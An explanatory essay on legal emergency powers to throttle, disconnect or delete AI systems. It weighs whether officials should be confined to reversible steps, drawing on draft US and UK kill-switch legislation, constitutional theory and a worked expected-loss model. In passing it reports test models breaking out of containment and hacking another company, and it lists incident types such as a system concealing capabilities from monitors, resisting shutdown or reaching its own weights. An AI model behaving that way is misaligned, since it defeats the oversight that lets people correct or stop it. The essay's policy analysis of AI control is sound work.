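# When inaction is the irreversible choice in an AI emergency

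## Emergency powers over AI and the limit to reversible steps

Emergency powers over artificial intelligence (AI) are legal powers to order, at short notice, that an AI system be slowed down, disconnected or shut off. Governments hold few such powers today, and during 2026 lawmakers in the United States and Britain drafted new ones. Anyone drafting such a power has to decide whether to limit officials to actions they can later undo.

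A hypothetical case shows why that is difficult. At two in the morning, the security staff of an AI company phone a government duty officer. Large encrypted files are leaving the company's network, and the staff suspect that they contain the weights of its newest frontier model, one of the most capable models of its day. *Model weights* are the numbers that a model has learned in training; anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The thieves cannot read the files without a decryption key, and they seem to be working their way towards the server that stores it. Twice the staff have cut every connection they could find, and twice the traffic has resumed by another route. The officer could order the staff to destroy the key, which would be sure to work if they did it before the thieves reached it. The stolen files would then stay unreadable for good, but so would the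 company's own copies, and the company would lose a model that took months and hundreds of millions of dollars to train. That loss would be for nothing if the traffic turned out to be a badly configured backup, but if the officer waits for proof and the thieves reach the key, nobody can undo the theft.

### Terms

*Fast emergency authority* is the power to give such an order within minutes or days, before a court or legislature has reviewed the case. A *reversible step*, such as suspending customers' access or isolating a server, is a measure officials can lift to largely restore the earlier state. An *irreversible step*, such as deleting the only copy of a model or destroying hardware, is one whose main effect nobody can undo. Destroying the key is also irreversible because it has the same effect as deleting every copy at once.

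The *reversibility limit* is the rule that fast emergency authority covers only reversible steps. An *exception* is legal permission to take a named irreversible step under that authority. Any such power needs a *trigger*, meaning the facts officials must establish and the standard of proof they must meet before using it.

The duty officer can err by doing more than the danger turns out to have required (*over-reaction*) or by doing less (*under-reaction*). How much the officer can learn before acting depends on the *window*, the time between the first sign of danger and the point after which nobody can undo the harm. In the case above, the window closes when the thieves have both the files and the key. The theft may then lead to *proliferation*, the spread of a model or its capabilities to holders whom no single authority can control. A model can also get out without a thief through *autonomous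 spread*, in which an AI system copies itself, or starts new instances, on machines its operator does not control.

*Containment* holds a system where it is. *Neutralisation* removes the threat so that officials can lift the containment. A *preservation copy* is a sealed copy of weights and logs, kept so that a reviewer can examine or reverse a deletion. Having such a copy can turn an irreversible step into a reversible one. If the company had a second copy of the key in an offline safe that the thieves could not reach, destroying the first would be reversible.

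### Three senses of "reversible"

A step can be reversible in three senses. The order is reversible if officials can withdraw it or a court can cancel it. Stopping the system is reversible if engineers can restart it in the state it was in. The consequences are reversible if the people who lost something because of the stop can recover it or get fair compensation.

Suppose an official shuts down a model that a hospital uses to schedule operations, then withdraws the order at noon. The model is running again by one o'clock, but a patient whose surgery was delayed has got worse, and restarting the model doesn't reverse that. If someone smashes a rack of ordinary servers, no engineer can restart them, but money for replacements covers most of the loss as long as the data exist somewhere else. A rule based only on whether the machine can be restarted would allow the hospital shutdown and forbid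 smashing the servers, which is probably the wrong way round.

Stopping an AI system also does not undo what it has already done. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps by using other software. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt such systems, lists messages already sent, orders and payments placed, and records changed as effects that no halt can undo.

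### The measures, from mildest to harshest

| Measure | What it does | Can officials undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Slows the model or limits its computing power | Yes, almost at once |
| Suspending access | Shuts out one account, one pattern of use or every user | Yes, though work that depended on the model may suffer lasting damage |
| Isolating servers | Disconnects machines from the network and leaves them running | Yes, but whatever has already left stays outside |
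| Cutting power | Stops every machine on the supply | Mostly; unsaved work and some logs may not survive |
| Deleting copies | Erases the weights, or the key that makes them readable | Only if another copy exists |
| Destroying hardware | Wrecks chips or storage | No, though money can replace equipment that held no unique data |
| Shutting down parts of the internet | Cuts off whole networks or regions | The connections return; the losses of everyone who relied on them may not |

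A harsher measure is not necessarily harder to reverse. Cutting off a region's internet would hurt more people than any other measure here, but engineers can switch it back on. Deleting a single set of weights could be permanent even if it inconvenienced only one company. The effect of deletion also depends more on the circumstances than that of any other measure. Erasing a stolen copy from a thief's server takes nothing from the owner, while erasing the last copy destroys the model.

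The milder steps have a different weakness. Each stops only part of what is going on, so a step can be fully reversible and still fail to contain an agent. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools and services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different firms usually control them. If the model's provider stops the model from producing more output, other machines may still carry out instructions it has already issued. If the firm using the agent cuts off one tool, the program may retry or find another way to the same end. If someone shuts down the program's server, the program can start again elsewhere. Even a power cut stops only the machines on that supply, and it may corrupt the logs that investigators need.

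### The law in force

Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed include a binding stop requirement. Perez counted an instrument as having one if it let a public authority order a halt, required a private party to stop, or required builders to make a system that people can halt. The survey included statutes from the United States, the European Union, China, South Korea and Vietnam, as well as international agreements, technical standards and companies' safety policies. The seven are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures (on generative AI services and on human-like chatbots), two South Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

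Only three of these provide a way to stop a system while it is running. The EU's act requires a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk systems, but gives control of it to the people and companies that use the system, not to any public authority. The European Commission can make a provider withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the market. Vietnamese agencies can require a temporary suspension or a recall after a serious incident. Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization comes closest to an ordinary emergency power. The head of any central government agency may require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and they must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the law spreads the power across the whole central government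 and sets up no organisation to use it.

The other four apply to a service or its use. Chinese regulators can order a provider to suspend a service, generally after the provider has refused to correct a fault. California's act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within ninety-six hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made.

The United States has no AI-specific power to stop a running system. When the government forced two of the developer Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, it used export controls. The survey leaves out general laws like these, which officials can apply to AI when they need to. None of the instruments in force covers the servers a deployed agent runs on, the chips or the power supply, and Perez's account of the seven describes no power to order anyone to delete weights or destroy equipment. Current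 AI law stays within the limit to reversible steps, mostly because it contains so little emergency authority of any kind.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would change that. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Days earlier, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), models being tested at OpenAI had broken out of their test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Perez calls the bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. An earlier Californian bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to keep the ability to carry out a full shutdown, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. H.R. 9917 went to a House subcommittee and has not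 become law.

The bill applies to AI systems whose computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to be able to stop inference (the running of a trained model to produce outputs), cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. A company that disobeyed would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

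The Secretary may act on four kinds of "covered incident":

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
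- the system escapes control, which means that it pursues a goal nobody intended, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

All four count only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's flaws in a controlled environment. It is unclear whether this exception covers the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test but reached other people's computers.

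The Secretary must also determine that an incident "has occurred". Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the sponsors' press release, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text is narrower. The bill mentions evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident only as something for the Secretary to consider when setting the technical standard for companies, a graduated scheme that runs from throttling through disabling a capability to shutdown. Such evidence is not a ground for an emergency order. Concealment and interference with a shutdown count as incidents even without victims, so the Secretary could act on them before any serious harm. But if a system malfunctions on a large scale without escaping control, the Secretary would have to wait for the deaths or the damage.

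Once an order arrives, the company must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records of what the system has been doing, "as soon as practicable". It must also notify users where it can and confirm that it has complied. Perez notes that H.R. 9917 is the only one of the American proposals to require this preservation. The bill never uses the word "reversible", but the preservation duty achieves much of what a reversibility limit would. The list of possible measures is open-ended, but an order to delete a model would conflict with the duty to preserve it.

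The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company may also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order has no expiry date. A shutdown could therefore be reversible, in that the order can be lifted and the machine restarted, and still last until the company's business could not recover.

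None of this would help the duty officer much. The bill covers a model's unauthorised access to its own weights, but not theft of the weights by outsiders. If the company has not yet released its newest model, the definitions may not cover that model at all, because they depend on whether a company offers the system to others. The one step sure to work would also breach the duty to preserve.

### The British proposal

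In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and eleven other MPs from several parties proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Computer Weekly reported that Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, backed it. The amendment, published by the UK Parliament as *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of an AI system or a whole data centre.

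Its trigger is more forward-looking than the American one. The minister would need "reasonable grounds to believe" that an AI system has caused or contributed to a security or operational compromise of important networks, and that the compromise carries a reasonable likelihood of catastrophe, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. The minister could therefore act before a catastrophe occurred, but would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey a direction, rehearse for one, and complete a review before they restarted. The High Court could cancel the requirements or order compensation, which is the only provision in either text that deals directly with repairing the consequences.

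The amendment has no equivalent of the duty to preserve weights. If the minister reasonably believes that an operator is breaking the rules or may be about to, the regulations could permit officials to close premises, turn systems off and "take any other action necessary to control the risk". Read literally, that last power could include destroying something. Sobel's clause is therefore looser than H.R. 9917 on irreversible steps, apparently without anyone intending an exception.

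The clause has not become law. The Commons debated it on 16 June 2026 along with many other new clauses (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, which he called a "vital safety net" (Kelly, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, 2026). The government rejected the idea in September. *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (Slashdot, 2026) reports the government's reason, which was that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if the same system remained available or others developed it abroad. This objection concerns the reach of a British order, so it would apply equally to the mildest suspension.

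On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment, a new clause that Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026) criticises the clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* and reads it as giving very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as going through Parliament.

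### The limit and the objection

Under the reversibility limit, officials who act within minutes or days, on incomplete evidence and before any court review, may take only steps they can later undo. A mistaken order then wastes time and money, but the system is still there for whoever reviews the decision.

The objection to allowing only reversible steps is that waiting can also have permanent effects. Nobody can recall stolen model weights, published weights stay public, and it may never be possible to fully remove a system that has copied itself. When only an irreversible step would work in time, an official who keeps to the limit accepts an irreversible outcome.

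## The case for allowing only reversible steps

The first argument for allowing only reversible steps is that a later review can undo them. Courts and legislatures can't properly examine an order issued in a hurry until afterwards, when they have time to hear both sides. A court can lift a mistaken suspension, and the company can have the model running again that day. But if an official had the last copy of the model deleted, the court could declare the deletion unlawful and award damages but could not restore the model.

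If an official deletes a model's weights and logs, damages would cover part of the company's loss. A company that still has its data and code can train a similar model, and the government could pay for the computing power and the lost sales. But money can't replace the evidence investigators need to find out why the model behaved dangerously and whether the danger was as great as it looked. The deletion would also destroy most of what a court would need to judge whether it was justified.

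### Ignorance at the start

The people who act first in an emergency also know the least about it. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), a proposal for how democracies should govern themselves after terrorist attacks, explains why this is almost inevitable. The security services would have stopped the plot if they had understood it, so a successful attack is a sign that they did not. In the first days they "will be striking out blindly". Ackerman still wants them to act, because widespread arrests may catch a few real conspirators and prevent a second attack. But most detainees will be innocent, so Ackerman would keep the detentions short and fully compensate the innocent for the time they lost.

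The duty officer with the suspicious network traffic is in the same position. By morning, the company's staff may know whether the traffic is a theft or a badly configured backup. If the officer only isolates a server, they can still change course when they find out, but they can't once the key is gone. This argument assumes that the officer will learn the truth before the harm is done, and in a theft the clearest proof may be that the thieves have succeeded.

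### Officials with motives of their own

So far we have assumed that the official is honest. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), Rossiter studied how the United States, Britain, France and Weimar Germany governed themselves in crises. He found occasions in British and American history when governments claimed to be imposing martial law to deal with an internal crisis, but did so only to keep a privileged group in power.

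Such an official gains most from acts that nobody can reverse. Suspending a rival's model, or the model of a company that supports the opposition, works only until a court or a new government lifts the suspension. Deleting the model or wrecking the chips it runs on is permanent. Seizing the chips is only partly reversible. A later government can return them after six months, but the owner can't recover the computing that the holder got from them in that time. Since only a few companies can build frontier models, destroying one could change who holds power in a country as well as who leads a market.

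Allowing only reversible steps denies a dishonest official the most valuable of these acts, but it leaves others, such as the open-ended shutdown order that H.R. 9917 would permit. Anyone who supports the restriction for fear of misuse therefore has reason to want a time limit as well.

### A rule or a balancing test

Lawmakers could instead tell officials to weigh the danger against the damage. H.R. 9917 does this by requiring an order to be proportionate to the incident. In *Chaos and Rules*, a study of how constitutional governments respond to violent crises, Gross (2003) doubts that such tests restrain anyone. He argues that flexible standards are easy to manipulate, that frightened people give less weight to the values they normally treat as fundamental, and that judges seldom block the government. Rossiter had reached much the same view, that executives usually ask for more power than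 they need and courts can do little about it.

A rule that allows deletion only when another copy exists leaves less room for argument. An engineer ordered to delete a set of weights can ask whether there is another copy and refuse if nobody can show one. That check takes minutes and requires no legal training. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The rule would settle at least part of what officials may do.

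The rule of allowing only reversible steps is clearest for deletion, which a later review can do the least to repair. It is less clear for the hospital shutdown, which an official who looked only at the machine could call reversible despite the harm to the patient.

### From the Roman dictator to rising majorities

The idea that emergency power should leave the existing order intact is older than AI. In the Roman Republic, the Senate could propose in a crisis that the consuls, the two chief executives, appoint a dictator. Ackerman describes the safeguards. The consul who made the appointment could not choose himself, and the dictator served for at most six months, with no renewal. His job was to defend Rome against invasion or domestic upheaval. He could not start an offensive war or judge civil cases, and he depended on the Senate for money. About ninety men held the office over three hundred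 years, and none overstayed. Rossiter adds that, by convention, a dictator resigned as soon as he had finished the task. But *Crisis Government*, an encyclopedia article, describes how generals in the civil wars of the first century BC later turned the dictatorship into permanent rule, which led to Caesar and his successors.

Rossiter drew on the Roman example for eleven criteria by which citizens could judge a modern emergency government. Most of them follow from such a government's purpose, which is to end the crisis and restore normal times. Someone other than the person who will hold the power should declare the emergency and end it. The government should set an end date at the outset, change procedures no more than the crisis requires, answer afterwards for everything it did, and return the country as nearly as possible to its earlier condition.

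The sixth criterion, that emergency measures "should never be permanent in character or effect", comes closest to the reversibility limit. In Rossiter's examples, which are legal, a government should not use temporary powers to make lasting changes to the law or the structure of the state without the legislature's express approval, and regular courts should later review the sentences that special courts passed. He warned that some institutions are easy to break down in a crisis and far harder to restore.

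Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004) sorted emergency powers into types in *The Law of the Exception*. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides theorists into legalists, who want governments to meet every crisis by lawful means and under constraints, and extralegalists, who think a serious enough crisis calls for action outside the law. Rossiter was mostly a legalist, and so is Ackerman, who would allow short-term emergency measures but forbid permanent restrictions.

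Ackerman would keep emergencies short mainly by requiring larger and larger majorities to extend them. After an attack, the executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was in session and for two weeks at most if it was not. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60 per cent of the vote, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. After six to eight months, just over a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency. Opposition members would hold most seats on the oversight committees and have immediate access to all the documents, so that the government could not win the votes by hiding its mistakes.

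Rising majorities can control only a measure that needs renewal. Legislators can end a detention or a long shutdown of an AI system by declining to renew it. But if an official orders a model deleted on the first day, the deletion is complete before anyone votes, and no majority can bring the model back.

A similar worry lies behind bans on amending a constitution during an emergency, which stop a frightened majority from making changes that would outlast its fear. *Emergency Unamendability* notes that President George W. Bush's approval reached 90 per cent after the attacks of September 2001, and suggests that an amendment cutting the legal rights of terrorism suspects could well have passed, even though the American constitution is extraordinarily hard to amend.

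This tradition supports the limit only indirectly. The Roman dictator had to give up his office, but he could order executions, which cannot be reversed. Rossiter was mainly worried about lasting changes to laws and institutions, and deleting one company's model would not ordinarily change the constitution. The tradition applies more strongly when a model is so important that destroying it would shift power to the government, a party or a company in a way that the next election could not correct.

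### When keeping the rule would mean catastrophe

Rossiter himself raised the difficulty with the sixth criterion, which is that a permanent act might be indispensable to ending the crisis. In that case, he wrote, the act "must be resolutely taken and openly acknowledged", and the people or their legislature must eventually approve it. His example was Abraham Lincoln, who took the revolutionary and permanent step of freeing slaves during the American Civil War to preserve the Union.

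Rossiter covered this problem in a paragraph, but Gross built a whole theory on a similar answer, which he calls the extra-legal measures model. The model starts by assuming that emergencies call for extraordinary responses, that constitutional arguments have never restrained governments much during them, and that whatever a government does in an emergency will probably carry over into ordinary law afterwards.

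Gross then imagines that the police are holding someone who has planted a bomb in a crowded shopping mall. They are certain that this person knows where it is and that only torture will produce the answer in time. Gross expects the police to use torture whatever the law provides. If the law made an exception for such cases, officials would stretch it to cover others, and the state would have declared torture acceptable. Gross proposes this instead:

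1. The ban stays in the law, with no exception for emergencies.
2. An official who believes that only a forbidden act can prevent a catastrophe commits the act, knowing that it is illegal.
3. The official openly tells the public what happened and why.
4. The public decides what should follow, either directly or through its representatives. It may force the official to resign or to face impeachment, prosecution or a lawsuit. Or it may ratify the act: the legislature can pass a law protecting the official from liability, prosecutors can decline to bring charges, a jury can acquit, a president can pardon, and voters can re-elect.
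5. Ratification does not necessarily make the act lawful, and the victims may still receive compensation.

The model separates two questions that people tend to confuse in a crisis: what the official should do to prevent the disaster, and whether doing it is legally and morally acceptable. An official can be right about how to prevent the disaster and still do something wrong that somebody has to answer for.

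Gross's best example is the case of George Little, a navy captain. During hostilities with France at the end of the eighteenth century, Congress allowed the navy to seize ships sailing *to* French ports. President John Adams ordered captains to seize ships sailing to or *from* them. Little obeyed and captured a Danish-flagged ship on its way out of France. In 1804 the Supreme Court ruled that the president's order could not make the seizure lawful, and Little had to pay damages. Congress later reimbursed him. The law had not changed, the people Little had wronged received their damages, and he did not end up poorer for having obeyed the president.

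After a British warship attacked the American frigate *Chesapeake* while Congress was in recess, President Thomas Jefferson bought munitions without the required approval from Congress. He then asked Congress to approve the spending, explaining that to wait for permission "would have lost occasions which might not be retrieved". Jefferson had judged inaction to be the irreversible choice, and he broke the rule without first asking anyone to change it.

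Under this model, a duty officer convinced that the thieves were about to reach the decryption key would breach the reversibility limit and order the staff to destroy the key. In the morning the officer would report the decision to Congress. If the investigation found a theft, Congress would probably protect the officer from liability and might compensate the company. If it found a backup, the officer could expect a lawsuit and perhaps a prosecution. Either way, the statute would still forbid officials to destroy a unique model on their own authority, and the next official could not cite the officer's decision as permission.

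That last point is the model's main appeal to anyone who fears that exceptions grow. Gross cites Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu*, the 1944 Supreme Court case about the removal of Japanese Americans from their homes. Jackson wrote that an unconstitutional military order is unlikely to outlast the emergency, but that once a court has approved it, the principle "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official who claims an urgent need.

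### Does it put officials outside the law?

The legal theorist David Dyzenhaus thinks that this kind of reasoning gives up too much. If an official may decide when to step outside the law, legal control disappears just when people most need it. His *Constitution of Law* argues against Carl Schmitt, a fascist legal theorist of the Weimar period who held that law cannot govern a state of emergency. Dyzenhaus argues that recent American academics who tried to respond to the September 2001 attacks have ended up supporting Schmitt, and may even have made matters worse. Gross is one of the writers he criticises.

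Gross has a partial answer. The ban still applies to the official in the model, and a court can enforce it, as one did against Captain Little. Gross and Ní Aoláin (2009), in *Models of extra-legality*, also distinguish the model from political realism. Realists often argue that a democracy in acute danger should forget about legal niceties, whereas Gross wants the official to admit breaking a rule that still binds everyone.

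The answer is weaker on what the public may forgive. Gross accepts that the model, taken to its logical extreme, sets no limit on what people could ratify. He replies that no constitution would have saved people who chose to ratify something monstrous. That may be true, but a public that gives its president 90 per cent approval after an attack is a weak check on what officials do in the following weeks. Ratification would protect people better if it came later, when they were calmer.

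Breaking the law in an emergency also sets an example. Rossiter quotes Machiavelli's warning that once officials get used to breaking the law for good purposes, others will soon break it for bad ones under the same pretext. Machiavelli concluded that a republic should provide a legal remedy for every emergency in advance. Gross thinks that an open confession does less damage, because an official who admits to breaking a rule acknowledges that the rule exists. Machiavelli and Gross disagree about whether bending the law or breaking it is the more dangerous habit, and examples from history can support either view.

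Dyzenhaus believes that law has enough moral resources to keep a government under the rule of law even under great stress. For AI, this view would favour a statute that states beforehand what officials may destroy and who must check them, a rival to Gross's answer. But he also thinks a legal procedure with too little substance can be worse than none, because it makes unchecked power look lawful. In *The Puzzle of Martial Law*, he treats "the use of law to kill off law" as a puzzle even where the aim is to preserve legal order. Someone who accepts his objection to Gross therefore has a reason to bring irreversible steps within the law, but only under controls that would stop a bad order.

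### Would anyone act?

In practice, an official who expects to be prosecuted may do nothing. Rossiter admitted that the prospect of being judged later could make officials too cautious, and that people judging in calm times might be unfair. But he also thought that courts, legislatures and the public would almost always accept a plea of necessity. Gross sees the fear of prosecution as an advantage because it discourages officials from breaking the law lightly. He believes they will still break it when the stakes are high enough.

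His own examples leave room for doubt. General Andrew Jackson ignored a court order and imprisoned the judge while defending New Orleans in 1815. The judge fined him $1,000, President James Madison refused to ratify Jackson's actions, and Congress took twenty-nine years to repay the money. A famous general could withstand those consequences, but a duty officer with less money and standing might not want to risk them.

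Certainty also matters. The police in Gross's story *know* that they are holding the right person and that torture will work, so their only risk is that the public will be ungrateful. The duty officer, however, merely suspects a theft. The officer could break the law, destroy a valuable model for nothing and then stand trial for it, whereas waiting is legal even if the theft succeeds. An officer who cared only about staying out of court would therefore wait, even if they thought theft slightly more likely than not.

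Lawmakers could reassure officials by promising to protect them, but then the ban would deter less. Gross acknowledges that something like this has already happened in the United States, where people can sue federal officials personally for violating their constitutional rights, but the government pays so regularly that officials can practically count on it. Automatic protection turns the ban into a formality, but if protection is truly uncertain, some officials will hold back when they ought to act. Nobody can set the right level of uncertainty beforehand, because it depends on how the public feels afterwards.

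Captain Little commanded a ship and a crew, but the duty officer in an AI emergency is on the telephone to a private company and has no access to the key. The company's staff have no duty to obey an illegal order and no protection if they do, and destroying the key would breach the company's duty under H.R. 9917 to preserve the weights. So Gross's model would require several people, probably including a lawyer, to agree within minutes to break the law. This is the strongest objection to relying on the model for AI.

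### What the limit still allows

Defenders of the limit can accept that some models ought to be destroyed, but they object to an official ordering it alone and in a hurry. The limit covers only fast emergency authority, so a court or legislature could still order a deletion after hearing the evidence and the owner's side. Officials would first isolate the system and seal a preservation copy, then apply for permission to destroy everything, including the copy. Rossiter likewise would let an emergency government take temporary measures but left permanent laws to parliaments.

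The limit also applies only to officials, so a company could still destroy its own key. In the hypothetical case, the staff could do that without any order. Their managers might refuse, since the company would lose its investment while most of the harm from a theft might fall on other people.

The limit is therefore fairly narrow. It forbids forcing an owner to give up something irreplaceable before anyone has reviewed the decision. How much harm the limit could do depends on whether a reversible step can contain the danger until the review is finished. Under H.R. 9917, even the first reconsideration, by the same Secretary who gave the order, could take a week. Disconnecting a server can usually contain the danger for that long, but the duty officer's company has already cut its connections twice, and the traffic resumed both times.

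## The case that the limit leads to doing too little

Suppose the thieves get the decryption key while the duty officer is still telling engineers to cut connections. The company has permanently lost control of its model, even though the officer obeyed the law. The reversibility limit restricts only the actions officials take, so it does not cover permanent losses caused by inaction.

### The argument in steps

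1. The limit allows officials with fast emergency authority to take steps they can undo and forbids steps they cannot undo.
2. It places no such test on what officials leave undone. Waiting is always lawful, and so is a reversible step too weak to work.
3. The limit therefore treats waiting as safe, even when waiting leads to a permanent loss.
4. In some AI emergencies, the harm will become permanent before any review can finish, and an irreversible step would prevent much more of it than any reversible one.
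5. In some of those emergencies, the harm is large enough and likely enough to outweigh the permanent damage that the irreversible step would do.
6. An official who obeys the limit then accepts a larger expected loss to avoid a smaller one.
7. So officials who obey the limit will sometimes do too little, and nobody will be able to put it right.

Steps 1 and 2 only describe the rule, but a defender of the limit could reject step 3. A legislature may know that waiting can be disastrous and still forbid deletion because it distrusts the people who would order it. Similarly, a ban on torture does not imply that the bomb in Gross's shopping mall is harmless. The argument works best against someone who supports the limit only because it prevents permanent mistakes, since the limit prevents permanent mistakes of action but not of inaction. Someone who supports it because they fear misuse can accept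 the conclusion and still think the limit is worth keeping.

Steps 4 and 5 are claims of fact. They depend on how long windows last and how well reversible steps work in practice.

### When the irreversible step is the better bet

Five numbers are enough to compare the two kinds of step:

- *p* is the probability that the danger is real;
- *L* is the loss if it is real and nobody checks it;
- *r* is the share of that loss that the best reversible step would avert;
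- *s* is the share that the best irreversible step would avert;
- *D* is the permanent damage that the irreversible step does, whether or not the danger is real.

If the official takes the reversible step, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. If the official takes the irreversible step, it is *p*(1 − *s*)*L* + *D*. As long as *s* is greater than *r*, the second figure is lower when

*p* > *D* / ((*s* − *r*)*L*)

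The denominator is the extra loss that the irreversible step would avert if the danger were real. When it is much larger than *D*, even a modest suspicion justifies the step.

Suppose *L* = 1,000 and *D* = 20, in units of $20 million. The stolen model would then do $20 billion of harm, and destroying the key would cost the company a $400 million model. Suppose also that the best reversible step would avert 60 per cent of the harm (*r* = 0.6) and destroying the key would avert 90 per cent (*s* = 0.9). Destroying the key would avert an extra 300 units of harm in a theft, so it is worth doing if the chance of a theft is above 20/300, or 6.7 per cent. An officer who thinks the chance is 10 per cent should destroy the key, because the expected loss is 30 with the key destroyed and 40 with only the reversible step. At 5 per cent the officer should keep the key, because the expected loss is 25 with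 it destroyed and 20 with only the reversible step.

Now suppose that the reversible step works better and averts 88 per cent of the harm. Destroying the key would then save only 20 more, which equals the loss it causes. The probability of theft would have to exceed 100 per cent to justify the irreversible step, so it is never justified, even if the officer is certain of the theft.

| Share averted by the reversible step (*r*) | Extra loss averted by the irreversible step | Irreversible step is better when *p* is above |
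|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 300 | 6.7% |
| 0.80 | 100 | 20% |
| 0.85 | 50 | 40% |
| 0.88 | 20 | never |

The threshold rises slowly at first and then very fast as containment becomes more effective. Once containment works fairly well, a small disagreement about how well it works can matter more than a large disagreement about whether the danger is real.

An official who acts at a threshold of 6.7 per cent will also usually be wrong. Acting each time the probability was exactly one in fifteen would, on average, destroy fourteen models unnecessarily for each theft prevented. The losses and savings would still be equal, since destroying fifteen models loses 300 units and preventing one theft saves 300, but few officials would keep their jobs after three such mistakes.

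The value of *r* should include whatever the reversible step makes possible later. Under the limit, an official can isolate a system today and a court can approve its deletion next week. Suppose the isolation has a 90 per cent chance of holding until the court decides, the deletion would then avert 90 per cent of the loss, and a failed isolation averts nothing. Then *r* is 0.81 and the threshold rises to 22 per cent, ignoring the damage the deletion would do. Waiting is valuable because the court will know more than the official did, but it loses most of that value if the isolation is likely to fail overnight.

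### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the reversible step does no harm, which is seldom true. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the American government stopped deepwater drilling for six months. Perez recounts that although the halt was temporary, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. If the reversible step does harm, the official should subtract that harm from *D*, which lowers the threshold.

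More seriously, the formula leaves out the harm that can come from granting the power at all. It assumes a single act by an official who estimates every number honestly, but a law gives the same power to everyone who will ever hold the office, including someone who exaggerates *p* to get rid of a political opponent's model. At a 10 per cent chance of theft, destroying the key in the first example saves an expected 10 units. If one abuse of the power did 500 units of damage, it would cancel the benefit of fifty such uses.

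*L* also has no upper bound. An official who puts the possible loss at 1,000,000 instead of 1,000 can justify destroying the model if the chance that the danger is real is greater than 1 in 15,000. Nobody can check an estimate like that overnight, and predictions of catastrophe are common enough in AI that an official could always find one to cite.

Some losses are also hard to put a number on. *D* would have to include the evidence that investigators lose and the owner's chance to be heard before losing something irreplaceable. If the model is important enough, *D* would also have to include a lasting shift in political power. *L* may be mostly deaths. The company bears *D* while strangers bear *L*, so an official who adds them up has already decided that one group may be made to bear a loss for the other's safety. A legislature that refuses to let officials decide this without a hearing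 has not miscalculated the losses.

The formula is therefore a poor instruction for a duty officer. It is more useful as a test for lawmakers, because it shows that anyone defending the limit must believe that *r* is usually close to *s*, that *D* is large, or that misuse of the power would cause more harm than the power would prevent.

### Permanent losses on both sides

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends that regulators who know little about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm buy an "option" to prevent it later. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while new information comes in.

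This is a good economic argument for the reversibility limit. Isolating a server costs the company some business, which is the premium, and keeps the model available in case the alarm was false. But Sunstein qualifies his own principle by warning that "irreversible harms are sometimes on all sides of social problems". Climate change, one of his main examples, shows how. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so delaying cuts has lasting effects, but a government that replaces coal with the wrong power stations can't get its money back either.

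The duty officer has the same problem. Regulators can keep a new pesticide off the fields while they study it, but the officer can't keep things as they are by waiting, because the files are already moving. Preserving the company's copy means accepting a risk that the thieves will get one too. Either loss would be permanent, but only destroying the company's copy counts as an irreversible *step*.

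In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein goes further, arguing that anyone who tries to guard against every risk will end up "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all". The reversibility limit avoids this paralysis only because it doesn't count the risks of waiting, which means an official can always comply by waiting.

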